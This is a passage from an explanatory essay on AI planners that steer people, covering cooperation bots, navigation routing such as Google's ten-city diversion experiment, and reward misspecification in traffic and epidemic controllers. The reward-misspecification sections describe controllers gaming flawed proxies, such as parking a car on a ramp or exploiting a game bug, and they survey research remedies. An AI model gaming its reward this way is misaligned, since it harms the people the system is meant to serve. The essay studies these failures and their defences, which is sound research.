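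That detail may explain the difference. A player in the ring could be stingy towards only the bot, while a player in the bot experiment had to treat all neighbours alike, and only about one in five was a bot. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It found that when players saw only anonymous group totals, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but partner labels did not.

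Bots can also affect how people later treat each other. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), Harrell and Traeger told some of their 4,171 participants that their partner was a bot. Those participants cooperated less with the bot and then less with their next human partner. A designer who measures only the session with the bots would miss this later effect.

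### What simulated networks add

In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023), two learning agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma that either could leave. When both learned from scratch, cooperation never took hold. It took hold when one agent always cooperated and both could reconsider the tie at every step. Having one agent that always shunned defectors was not enough by itself. Ostracism seems to reinforce cooperation that already exists, and in the human groups 60% to 70% of players were already cooperating at the start.

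*Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) studies up to 100,000 agents that learn, without a planner, how to treat each neighbour and when to replace one. When agents could change ties every round, cooperation exceeded 90% in all but the harsher dilemmas, and defectors ended up at the edge of the network. Cooperation dropped sharply when they could change ties only every 100 rounds, and partly recovered in mild dilemmas when they could do so only every 10,000 rounds. The agents cluster partly by design, because those that drop a neighbour look for a replacement that behaves as they do. No human experiment has run long enough to test for the same drop and recovery.

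How many bots a group needs is a separate problem. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, analysed a network with fixed ties, in which people copy successful neighbours and some members are bots that reward cooperation and punish defection. For these bots to make cooperation the more common choice, their share of the network must exceed

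(k · c/b − 1) / (k − 1),

where k is the number of neighbours, c the cost of cooperating per neighbour and b the benefit to each. With five neighbours and the 5-cent cost and 10-cent benefit of the human experiments, that is 37.5%. Bots made up less than a fifth of each person's neighbours in the 2020 experiment, which may be why those that copied their neighbour's last move didn't help. Too many bots also do harm, because they keep cooperators apart. In Fu and colleagues' main example, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network.

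### Is cooperation the right objective?

A group can have a high cooperation rate and still earn little. Suppose all 16 people in the human experiments are linked to one another and 12 cooperate. Each cooperator creates a net 5 cents for each of 15 neighbours, so the group gains $9 per round. If a planner instead splits everyone into isolated pairs and all 16 cooperate, the cooperation rate rises from 75% to 100%, but the group's gain falls to $0.80 per round.

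McKee and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding their planner for the players' money and a measure of the quality of its recommendations. This may help explain what it learned. A tie between a cooperator and a defector still adds 5 cents to the group's total, while a tie between two defectors adds nothing. A planner rewarded for the cooperation rate alone would have had less reason to keep defectors connected. In the 2020 experiment, the bots that helped people drop defectors reduced the number of ties at first, but by the last round these groups had as many ties as the groups without bots, so their high final cooperation rate didn't depend on a sparser network.

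In both experiments, people were also judged by their latest choice. Since players had to treat all neighbours alike, someone who stopped cooperating because two neighbours exploited them looked the same as a habitual free rider. Losing a tie because of this misjudgement cost a few cents in the game, but could do far more harm at work or in a small town.

Cooperation can also harm people outside the group. Suppose the two players are firms, and cooperating means keeping prices high. The matrix is the same, but each firm's high price costs customers 4. When both firms cooperate, together they gain 4 more than under mutual defection, and customers lose 8. Baumann and colleagues' planner would steer the firms into this cartel because its objective counts only the players' payoffs. None of the human experiments included outsiders whom a cooperative group could hurt.

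Tightly knit groups also risk groupthink and echo chambers, which Shirado and Christakis warn their method might encourage. Tacchetti and colleagues raise a similar concern about opaque algorithms that shape social ties, pointing to polarised opinion on social media. Rewarding a planner only for cooperation or money does not discourage these effects.

*Speaking of Opinions*, a 2026 review of how to model opinion manipulation, counts it as manipulation to steer self-interested agents towards cooperation, even when the goal is social welfare. The label fits hidden bots better than open recommendations that people can refuse. McKee and colleagues argue that communities should also be able to withdraw from such a system or resist its use. Their participants could turn down any single recommendation, but each played under only one planner, which they did not choose.

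## Navigation services that choose drivers' routes

The planners that suggested ties could only recommend them, and players were free to refuse. Similarly, navigation services such as Google Maps and Waze are institutions that can only advise drivers. They can't close a road or fine anyone who ignores them, but so many people follow their advice that it changes where a city's traffic goes.

The outcome also depends on what the service optimises. In *The power of collaboration*, an account of a field experiment, Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026) write that all the top navigation products route vehicles individually and that none yet optimises routes for the whole system.

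### The fastest route and the best assignment

If every driver takes the route that is fastest for them, traffic settles into a user equilibrium, in which nobody can save time by switching routes. The system optimum is the assignment of drivers to routes that minimises total travel time. The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the user equilibrium divided by that in the system optimum. For the two roads in the toll example, it is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) reviews literature which finds that the gap tends to be largest at intermediate levels of traffic. This is plausible, because drivers hardly delay one another on empty roads, and there is nowhere better to send them when every road is full.

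Suppose a service asks some drivers to take road A, which always takes an hour, and everyone else takes road B.

| Drivers who follow the advice to take A | Time on B (minutes) | Mean time (minutes) | Time a driver on A would save by refusing (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10% | 54 | 54.6 | 6 |
| 25% | 45 | 48.8 | 15 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | 30 |

Reaching the first 10% of drivers brings more than a third of the possible saving, so a service can be useful without reaching everyone. But as the advice works better, each driver on route A gains more by ignoring it.

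### Simulated cities with more and more users

Services that optimise each trip separately create a different problem by sending many people the same way. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. The researchers, from Italian public institutions, took trips from GPS records and requested routes for them from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following a service from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, in both light and heavy traffic. To imitate the other drivers' imperfect knowledge, the simulator multiplied each road's travel time by a random factor between 1 and 5, then assigned them the fastest resulting route.

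In light traffic, carbon dioxide emissions mostly fell as more drivers followed the services. When all drivers followed them, emissions were 2% to 5% lower in Florence and 7% to 11% lower in Milan, but three of the six services raised emissions slightly in Rome.

In heavy traffic, the benefits often weakened, vanished or reversed as adoption grew. Rome had the worst results. The best adoption level there ranged from 20% for Bing to 70% for TomTom's eco-routing, and at higher levels four services produced more emissions than no navigation at all, including TomTom's fastest routes (0.5% more), Google (2.2%) and Bing (9.1%). In Florence, the benefits peaked at 70% to 80% adoption and then shrank. In Milan, emissions kept falling with Google and TomTom up to full adoption, when they were 19% to 22% lower. Whether high adoption does harm therefore depends on the city and the service.

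Cornacchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to traffic being concentrated on fewer roads. At full adoption, vehicles used up to 14% fewer stretches of road, and the share of emissions on major roads in Florence rose from 18% to 36%. In Rome, the services sent traffic to major roads that were already busy. Results from a simple grid support the explanation. When all the drivers made the same trip, emissions kept falling as more of them took the fastest route, but when two streams of traffic crossed in the middle, the benefit levelled off. Eco-routing had the same problem, since a route that is clean for one car can become congested when thousands take it.

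The simulated services based their advice on typical traffic, not live conditions. A live service can divert later drivers once a road fills up, so the simulation may overstate the concentration. Cornacchia and colleagues instead expect repeated feedback between drivers and services to make it worse. Some evidence suggests that live information doesn't remove the problem. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) modelled dynamic routing and found that traffic improved when 30% to 60% of drivers followed it.

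Google's own simulation looks more favourable. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) found that the service's real-time navigation reduced travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% in Salt Lake City. But the Google researchers compared users' recommended routes with their usual ones on a single day in December 2020, at one level of adoption, and counted the savings only for the vehicles that the service routed. The Italian study counted every vehicle and varied adoption from none to all, so the two results can both be right. Google's figures can't show whether the gain would continue if everybody used the service.

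### Planners that aim for the system optimum

A central planner can avoid sending everyone down the same road by choosing all the routes together, but it is difficult to do this fast enough. In the system that Antonov and colleagues describe, drivers submit their destinations and the planner has 10 seconds to assign routes to the latest group. Each stretch of road carries a penalty that rises steeply with the number of vehicles on it, which favors spreading the vehicles out.

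The researchers trained a neural network on solved examples to select the stretches of road worth considering for each trip, and a conventional solver then chose the routes. On street networks from Prague, London, New York and Sydney, the average cost was less than 1% above what the solver achieved on the full network in 30 seconds. When the solver had only 10 seconds on the full network, the cost was about 35% higher.

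When Antonov and colleagues replayed the routes in a traffic simulator, about 6% of vehicles reached their destination within the hour, compared with under 4% when every vehicle took the shortest path. Both figures are low because the researchers deliberately overloaded the roads. Commercial services account for traffic and the shortest-path comparison doesn't, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a central planner would improve on Google Maps.

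Reinforcement learning can reach good assignments without a central solver by changing what each vehicle is rewarded for. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained simulated self-driving cars to choose between two routes. One group of cars minimised only their own travel time. The others also counted the delay they caused, which the researchers measured by removing one car at a time and rerunning the simulation. Counting this delay has the same purpose as charging drivers a toll equal to the harm they do, but without any payment.

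With the selfish reward, the self-driving cars took 62 to 66 seconds on average and human drivers 64 to 70, depending on the learning algorithm. When the reward included delays to everyone, the cars took 58 to 59 seconds and the humans 51 to 52. But the researchers had chosen a network in which the user equilibrium is also the system optimum. The social reward helped the cars find an outcome that suited everyone, which is easier than getting some of them to take a slower route.

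Training self-driving cars to choose routes would be risky on real roads. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, found that standard algorithms often failed to reach the best solution even in trivial cases, and warned that cars still learning could destabilise a city's traffic. Researchers can't rely wholly on simulation either, because they lack accurate models of how people choose routes. Human drivers may also lose out to well-trained cars. When *RouteRL* (2025) replaced 40 of 100 simulated human drivers in Cologne with self-driving cars, the cars arrived earlier than the remaining humans under every kind of behaviour tested.

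### When drivers refuse

Human drivers, unlike self-driving cars, may not take the route that navigation software picks. In *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) built an evacuation planner that accounts for refusals. Every 15 minutes it recommends routes, observes which ones people take, and updates its estimate of how they respond to advice. In the model, drivers who refuse fall back on a familiar route.

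In the model, drivers are more likely to comply if they know the recommended route and if recent advice has worked well, and less likely if it looks slow or congested. A simplified version of the formula, for an unfamiliar and uncongested route, gives the probability of compliance as

1 / (1 + exp(2d − 0.4)),

where d is the extra travel time in quarter-hours. About 60% of drivers accept a route that takes no longer than their usual one, 43% accept one that takes 5 minutes longer, and 17% accept one that takes 15 minutes longer. Guo and colleagues chose the underlying numbers themselves, so these percentages illustrate the problem and don't measure it.

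This means the planner can build up its credibility or use it up, since a bad detour now means fewer people will follow the next one. The planner also learns about compliance only when its advice differs from habit, because a driver who takes the usual road may or may not be following instructions. Guo and colleagues trained the planner with RL on simulated trips and tested it on part of the highway network of eastern Massachusetts, where all the usual routes share one vulnerable link. The planner produced lower costs than simpler planners that considered only the current departures, even when those planners knew exactly how drivers would respond. But the best bypasses took less than 1% longer than the usual routes on empty roads, so drivers had to sacrifice little to follow the advice.

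Larger sacrifices by drivers might bring larger gains. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González studied centralised routing in which drivers give varying weight to the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough for significant savings. According to Physics Today's *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016), the study covered Boston, San Francisco, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto, and the detours could add a few minutes to some drivers' trips.

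Limiting such detours is one way to make them acceptable. Antonov and colleagues cite earlier work in which no assigned route may exceed the driver's shortest one by more than a set amount. Drivers could also take turns. In the two-road example, a service could send half the drivers to A on odd days and the other half on even days, so that everyone would average 45 minutes. But each driver would still gain by taking road B on a day assigned to A, and the service couldn't stop them, because drivers can find road B without an app.

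A toll does stop them, and it also reaches drivers who don't use the service, but the authority has to set it high enough. Psarou and colleagues cite research in which tolls based on too low an estimate of the harm could do no better than no toll. Tolls also distribute the sacrifice differently from a rotation, in which everyone gives up the same amount of time. A toll diverts drivers who would rather lose half an hour than pay, and they are likely to be poorer on average.

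### Google's experiment in ten cities

Cornacchia and colleagues considered large experiments on real roads impractical, partly because drivers would have to consent. But in June 2026, *Nature Cities* published such an experiment, which Google had run in ten US cities, including Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta and Seattle.

Researchers picked about 100 congested stretches of road in each city and made Google Maps treat them as slower or costlier than they were, like a toll that existed only in the software's route calculations. For trips that would have used those roads, Maps recommended an alternative with a similar travel time on similar types of road. Over six months, Google alternated between the modified and normal software from day to day across each city. The modified software changed the recommendations for under 2% of observed trips.

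Switching whole cities was important because drivers share the roads. If Google had diverted a random half of its users, the other half would have benefited from the emptier roads, and the comparison would have understated the effect. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, identify this as a general weakness of experiments on recommendations, because other people's choices also affect the control group.

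Arora and Kreidieh report that speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted roads and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic. The gain across all affected roads was 0.5% at peak times. Fuel consumption on the targeted roads fell by 0.5% to 1%. An SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) adds that travel times fell by 0.7% and that speeds rose by about 4.6% where the researchers targeted highways, as in Los Angeles.

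The experiment is good evidence that a service can improve traffic for people who don't use it by diverting a few who do. The effects are small, as expected with so few diversions. The environmental benefit is less clear. Google mentions potential savings of thousands of tons of emissions per city per year, while SFGate puts the savings at about 1,000 metric tons a year, equivalent to about 200 vehicles. Google used a fixed adjustment rather than a learning planner, and offered only alternatives of similar length. Nobody yet knows how many drivers would accept a clearly slower route for the common good.

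Alternating days can't reveal slower reactions either. If faster roads led more people to drive, the extra traffic would appear on the normal days too. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, told SFGate that the team had kept the changes marginal because too much success would attract new traffic and cancel the gain.

Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the cities about the experiment. Drivers could refuse any route, but unless they knew about the experiment, they had no reason to suspect that the app was no longer choosing routes only to make their own trips as fast as possible. If services routinely route drivers this way and the drivers find out later, they may trust the advice less. Guo and colleagues' planner is meant to account for this loss of trust.

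### People who live beside the road

Total travel time leaves out the effects on people who aren't travelling. Suppose road A runs through a village, and each car on it brings noise and danger that villagers would value at half an hour of a driver's time. Sending half the drivers through the village saves an average of 15 minutes per driver, but the harm to villagers cancels out that saving. The best plan would send only a quarter of the drivers that way, which a planner rewarded only for reducing travel time could not discover.

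Cities have long used street design to keep through traffic out of residential areas. Planetizen (2018), a news site for urban planners, reported that navigation apps undo this by showing commuters and truckers routes through those areas. The apps can cause worse problems when they make mistakes. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a major Scottish road, as closed and sent its traffic down a single-track lane. People in three Perthshire villages couldn't leave their homes by road.

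Keeping traffic on main roads can still harm the people who live beside them. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that neighbourhoods beside highways and arterial roads, often on the edge of the city, would bear more of the pollution as adoption grows. In Atlanta, by contrast, Google's experiment moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the periphery. Restricting detours to similar types of road gave quiet streets some protection, but the published results cover speed, fuel and emissions, not the noise or danger for people along the new routes.

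Public authorities could represent those people. Google has worked with Seattle's transport department on guidance for traffic leaving stadiums, and Google Research's *Simulations illuminate the path to post-event traffic flow* reports that the plan saved 7 minutes per trip, which again measures only the benefit to drivers. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that cities use simulations like theirs to find where apps send traffic past schools and hospitals, then ask the companies for changes. Legal attempts to influence the apps' advice have had mixed success. According to Pujol (2026), in *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?*, a French decree of August 2022 required navigation apps to display each trip's environmental impact and offer a slower motorway option. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled it a year later at the request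 of Coyote, a maker of driving apps.

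## Traffic and epidemic controllers rewarded for the wrong measure

Navigation services can harm people who live beside the road because nobody measures what those people lose. A traffic controller can also fail the drivers it is meant to help if its designers reward it for something that only approximates what drivers want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) introduced a test of this failure in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that later researchers still use. They trained controllers in simulation on a deliberately flawed proxy, then scored them on a second measure, the "true reward", which was not used in training.

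### A car parked on the ramp

In the main experiment, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Most follow a standard formula for human driving, which makes them speed up on a clear road and brake when the car ahead is close. The controller drives a few self-driving cars. It receives the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars just ahead of and behind them, and decides how hard each self-driving car should accelerate or brake. It sets no rules, so it is a planner only in the loose sense that it regulates everyone's traffic through those few cars.

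The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed, which seems equivalent. Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of very different sizes on this proxy. The smaller ones learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. The larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, so the people on the ramp never arrived. Average speed still rose, because the highway cars far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars.

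The two measures can diverge, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose 20 cars each have 10 km to travel, and two of them start on the ramp.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stay parked |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 18 highway cars | 60 km/h | 75 km/h |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 50 km/h | 0 |
| Mean speed | 59 km/h | 67.5 km/h |
| Mean travel time, one hour in | 10.2 minutes | 13.2 minutes and rising |

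The last row includes the time the parked cars have waited so far, which adds 6 minutes to the mean for every further hour. During the first half hour, parking looks better even on this measure, so an authority that checked travel times only briefly would also miss the problem. With these speeds, parking raises the mean speed as long as no more than four of the 20 cars are on the ramp, because the small gains of the many moving cars add up to more than the parked cars lose by standing still.

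The change from merging to parking came suddenly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Because of it, good results from a small controller are weak evidence about a larger one trained on the same proxy. It isn't obvious why the smaller networks didn't learn to park, since stopping a car is easy. Giving a traffic controller finer control over its acceleration also lowered its true reward, while its proxy score stayed about the same.

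They also tested whether software could detect a bad controller by comparing its actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. In the merging experiment with average speed as the proxy, three detectors rated a bad controller as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time; guessing would give 50%. On another traffic proxy, the best of the three did so only 57% of the time.

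### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort bad proxies into three kinds. A proxy has the wrong weights if it includes everything that matters but gives some of it too much or too little importance. A city that wants short commutes and low emissions might penalise hard acceleration too lightly. A proxy uses the wrong concept if it replaces the goal with a different measure, such as average speed instead of commute time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right thing in too few places. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets, much as the authority with sensors only on road B emptied that road.

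The researchers built nine proxies across four simulated environments: traffic, a Covid-19 epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five the behaviour changed suddenly.

| Kind of proxy | Proxies tested | Lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 |
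| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights in the reward did the least damage in this small sample. Penalizing acceleration too lightly did no harm in traffic, but penalizing lane changes too lightly did. Giving health too little weight in the epidemic controller's proxy reward also did no harm.

One proxy reward based on the wrong concept still improved the intended score. In the game Riverraid, a plane flies over a river and normally scores points by shooting enemies. Pan and colleagues instead rewarded it for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, then measured the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less but steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both the proxy reward and the game score rose. Some networks still gamed the proxy by exploiting a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

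The other Riverraid proxy underweighted smooth movement. Pan and colleagues list it as harmless because larger networks did not do worse on it. But in a separate test, they trained on the same proxy for longer, and the true reward fell after both rewards had risen at first. The count of five therefore depends partly on how hard one optimises, and on whether one does so with larger networks or longer training.

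### Lockdowns before anyone looks ill

The epidemic controller sets the strictness of social distancing, on a five-level scale, in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. Each day it receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and can raise, lower or keep the current level. Like the Covid-19 planner from Zheng's group, it balances health against the economy. The true reward also includes the political downside of restrictions, which the proxy leaves out.

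Larger networks imposed strict rules sooner than smaller ones. This did well on both measures in the proxy, keeping intensive care units emptier and restrictions lighter on average. But the strict rules came when hospitals were quiet and people could see little reason for them. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because such rules may provoke unrest.

This case is much less clear than the parked car. The researchers assumed there would be a political backlash without measuring it. A government might also persuade people to accept an early lockdown by explaining that it would be shorter. But the simulated population changes its behaviour whenever the rules change. If real people ignored rules that seemed pointless, early restrictions would do less for health than the simulation predicts, and the missing consideration would matter even to a planner whose only goal was to reduce infections.

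### Why a sensible proxy fails once optimised

Average speed looks like a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which came up in the two-road example, makes this precise.

It needs a reference policy (the "base" in that example), such as typical human driving. Let P be the proxy reward at a given moment and T the true reward. P is a correlated proxy if, averaged over the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy,

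mean of [(P − mean P) / sd P] × [(T − mean T) / sd T] = r, with r above 0,

where sd is the standard deviation. This is the usual correlation coefficient, so r = 1 is perfect agreement. As before, the threshold for reward hacking is the true reward that the reference policy earns. Requiring a correlation rules out measures that were never any good, but it puts no limit on how far P and T may diverge in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

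The correlation therefore depends on both the proxy and the behaviour under which it is measured. In the merging experiment, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward under networks trained on the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one under a controller that imitated human drivers, who rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely. Most of Pan's other proxies kept a strong positive correlation even after training, but several still did harm, so a strong correlation does not prove that a proxy is safe.

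### A penalty for unfamiliar situations

If the proxy fails mainly in situations that ordinary behaviour seldom produces, one remedy is to keep the controller away from them. Laidlaw and colleagues train it to maximise

proxy reward − λ × √χ²,

where χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of

(frequency under the new policy / frequency under the reference policy) − 1.

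Suppose a self-driving car spends half its time waiting on the ramp under the new policy. If nothing else differs between the policies, χ² is about 1.8 when cars wait there 10% of the time under the reference policy, and about 24 when they wait there 1% of the time. It grows without limit as that share approaches zero. In practice the frequencies are unknown, so a second neural network is trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and the training procedure subtracts reward for behaviour that the network can easily identify as the new policy's.

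The penalty comes with a guarantee. If a policy raises the proxy by p standard deviations, it raises the true reward by at least

(1/r) × (p − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

standard deviations. With r = 0.6 and p = 1, a policy with a χ² of 1.25 is certain to improve the true reward by at least 0.18. With a χ² of 5 and the same proxy gain, the formula promises only that any loss will be no greater than about 1.31. The reasoning is that whatever the proxy leaves out averages to a known amount under the reference policy, and can cause a large loss only if the new policy shifts heavily towards situations where it is bad. The better the correlation, the smaller the penalty needs to be. But the guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations and actions the reference policy also produces.

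In the traffic experiment, the reference policy imitates the formula for human driving. In the pandemic experiment, it imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments actually used. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| What the controller followed | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 |
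| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.26 |
| Proxy with the penalty | −1,150 | −11.17 |
| True reward (impossible in practice) | −930 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented the disaster in both cases. In traffic, it also achieved 84% of the possible improvement over the reference policy. In the pandemic, where the reference policy was based on what governments had done, it achieved only 11%, or 16% in a version that compares the situations each policy reaches instead of the actions it takes.

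A more common penalty, which developers use when training language models, compares only the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. In the pandemic simulation, it produced no real improvement over the reference policy. Small changes in daily decisions can add up to a very different epidemic, and penalizing each decision separately can miss this.

These results also use the best penalty strength, which the researchers picked by looking at the true reward. A real authority couldn't do that, and the choice matters a great deal. In traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave a median of −54,350, nearly as bad as no penalty. In the pandemic, half the best strength gave −27.16.

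### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. They consider every possible true reward whose correlation with the proxy equals r, find the one under which a given policy would do worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible in that case. The worst case has an exact formula, so the computer doesn't have to search for it. In standard deviations, the improvement over the reference policy is then

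r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

For the two policies above, the formula gives a gain of 0.20 and a loss of 1.00, slightly better than Laidlaw's figures because it gives the exact worst case instead of a cautious bound. A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designers listed, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, and optimizes only for the worst-case weights.

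Liu and colleagues compared both versions with Laidlaw's penalty in the same simulated environments. The traffic scores use a different scale from those in the previous table, so they are comparable only within this table.

| | Traffic: worst case | Traffic: true reward | Pandemic: worst case | Pandemic: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | −1,004 | 0 | −12.01 |
| Laidlaw's penalty | −19,600 | −666 | −5,310,000 | −12.84 |
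| Robust method | −268 | −750 | −63 | −11.01 |
| Robust method, listed features | −11,900 | −675 | −682,000 | −9.90 |

The robust method did far better in the worst case, which is what it trains for. On the true reward that the researchers had specified, Laidlaw's penalty did best in traffic and worst in the pandemic. In the pandemic, it raised the proxy reward from −12.01 to −10.61 but left the true reward slightly below that of the reference policy. This is reward hacking by Laidlaw's own definition, even though the penalty is meant to prevent it. In the original experiments, policies trained with the penalty had beaten the reference policy.

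The method scales every candidate reward so that the reference policy scores 0, so a negative score in the worst-case columns is worse than changing nothing. In principle, a policy trained this way should never score below 0, because it could copy the reference policy. The trained controllers did score below 0, so the training did not find the best policy for its objective. The robust method made the possible loss much smaller but did not eliminate it.

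The version with listed features came closer to a guarantee, but only against errors in how the proxy weighted its features. When Liu and colleagues allowed only true rewards built from the proxy's features, this version's worst-case score was above the reference policy's by 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they allowed the features of the actual true reward, which included some the proxy lacked (commute time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic), the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

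Both remedies also depend on r, which nobody knows in advance. Liu and colleagues trained their general robust method with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. Seven produced a lower true reward than the reference policy in traffic, and six did in the pandemic. They chose the value with the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without knowing the true reward, and in each environment the value they chose beat the reference policy. They also suggest estimating r from a sample of situations in which someone has measured the true reward directly. For an epidemic, that might mean surveying people about particular restrictions and checking how well their answers match the proxy.

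### Planted faults and simulated people

Pan and colleagues deliberately made all nine proxies wrong, and both later teams reused faults from that collection. The experiments show that a controller can exploit a plausible error and that stronger optimisation can make the result worse. They can't show how often real authorities make such errors, so five out of nine is not an estimate of the risk in practice. The results also don't show how well the remedies would work against an error that nobody had planted.

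The researchers also decided which measure was "true", and in the insulin environment two teams made opposite choices. Pan and colleagues took the cost of treatment as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Their larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive at $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. They counted this as misalignment from the point of view of a patient who struggles to pay. Laidlaw and colleagues took health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, so the same result would count as a success in their paper. Choosing between the two measures requires a judgement about what patients value, but neither team asked patients.

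The people in these simulations can't object either. Real drivers stuck behind a parked car would sound their horns, reverse off the ramp or call the authority, and someone would switch the controller off, so the most dramatic example is less worrying than it looks. On a real road, engineers can also put hard limits on what a controller may do, which none of these experiments included. Faults with slower or less visible effects, such as resentment of early lockdowns or a social media feed that holds users' attention without serving them, would be harder to notice.

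### When the reform is meant to depart from current practice

A reference policy is easy to accept when current practice is decent and the aim is to improve it a little. But many reforms start from the belief that current practice is bad, and the penalty then works against the reform because it grows with every step away from what people do now. Laidlaw's threshold has a similar weakness. A policy doesn't count as reward hacking if it does at least as well as the reference policy, so a policy that neglects the people on the ramp can pass if the reference policy already neglects them.

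An authority that has never charged a toll on road B has no record of what happens under one, so the guarantee doesn't cover the toll that would cut mean travel time by a quarter. Trials would provide that record. If the authority now wants to charge the toll every day, χ² is 1 if it has already charged it on half of all days, and 19 if it has charged it on one day in 20. Google's experiment, which switched its routing software from day to day, produced this kind of record for mild diversions.

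A reference policy could come from a pilot scheme or another city instead of the status quo, just as Laidlaw's pandemic reference drew on several governments' strategies. An authority could also move in stages, checking after each one that the proxy still tracks what people value before using the new practice as the reference for the next. Laidlaw and Liu both kept the reference policy fixed throughout training, so their experiments don't show how well this staged approach would work.

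Trials help only if they include situations where the consideration missing from the proxy matters. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, the pandemic reference policy scored −12.01 on both the proxy and the true reward, which suggests that it never incurred the political cost that the proxy leaves out. The two rewards would then be almost perfectly correlated in its record, and Laidlaw's formula would give almost no penalty, even though the record contains no information about that cost.

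The early lockdown also shows that unfamiliarity is a poor test of whether a policy is bad. The lockdown might be a mistake that the public would reject, or a better policy that governments had been too slow to adopt, and the penalty discourages it equally in both cases. Finding out which would require asking the public or trying the policy on a small scale.

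## Speed limits set by learning agents on a working highway

The controller that parked a car on a ramp existed only in simulation, but learning agents have controlled real traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. On 8 March 2024 they took over the electronic speed-limit signs on 67 gantries, the frames that span the road, along 17 miles in each direction. The highway carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. Engineers at Vanderbilt University trained the agents for the Tennessee Department of Transportation. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as the first of its kind on a real highway.

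Drivers on this road often reach the back of a queue at full speed. Lower limits on the stretch before the queue give them time to slow down, which should prevent rear-end crashes.

### What the agents observe and choose

Each gantry is an agent, and all of them use the same neural network. Every 30 seconds, an agent receives five numbers: the traffic speed and occupancy (how much of the time vehicles cover a sensor) near its own gantry, the same two figures at the next gantry upstream, and the limit just chosen at the next gantry downstream. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The agents choose in sequence, starting with the gantry that drivers reach last, so each can coordinate its limit with the one drivers will see next.

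The reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The first penalises high limits in congestion, which teaches the agents to recognise it. The second favours limits that step down gradually towards the back of a queue, and the third favours high limits when the road is clear. The reward is a proxy because all three terms measure what the signs show rather than crashes or travel times. Data from the road is needed to tell whether better-arranged signs make trips safer or faster.

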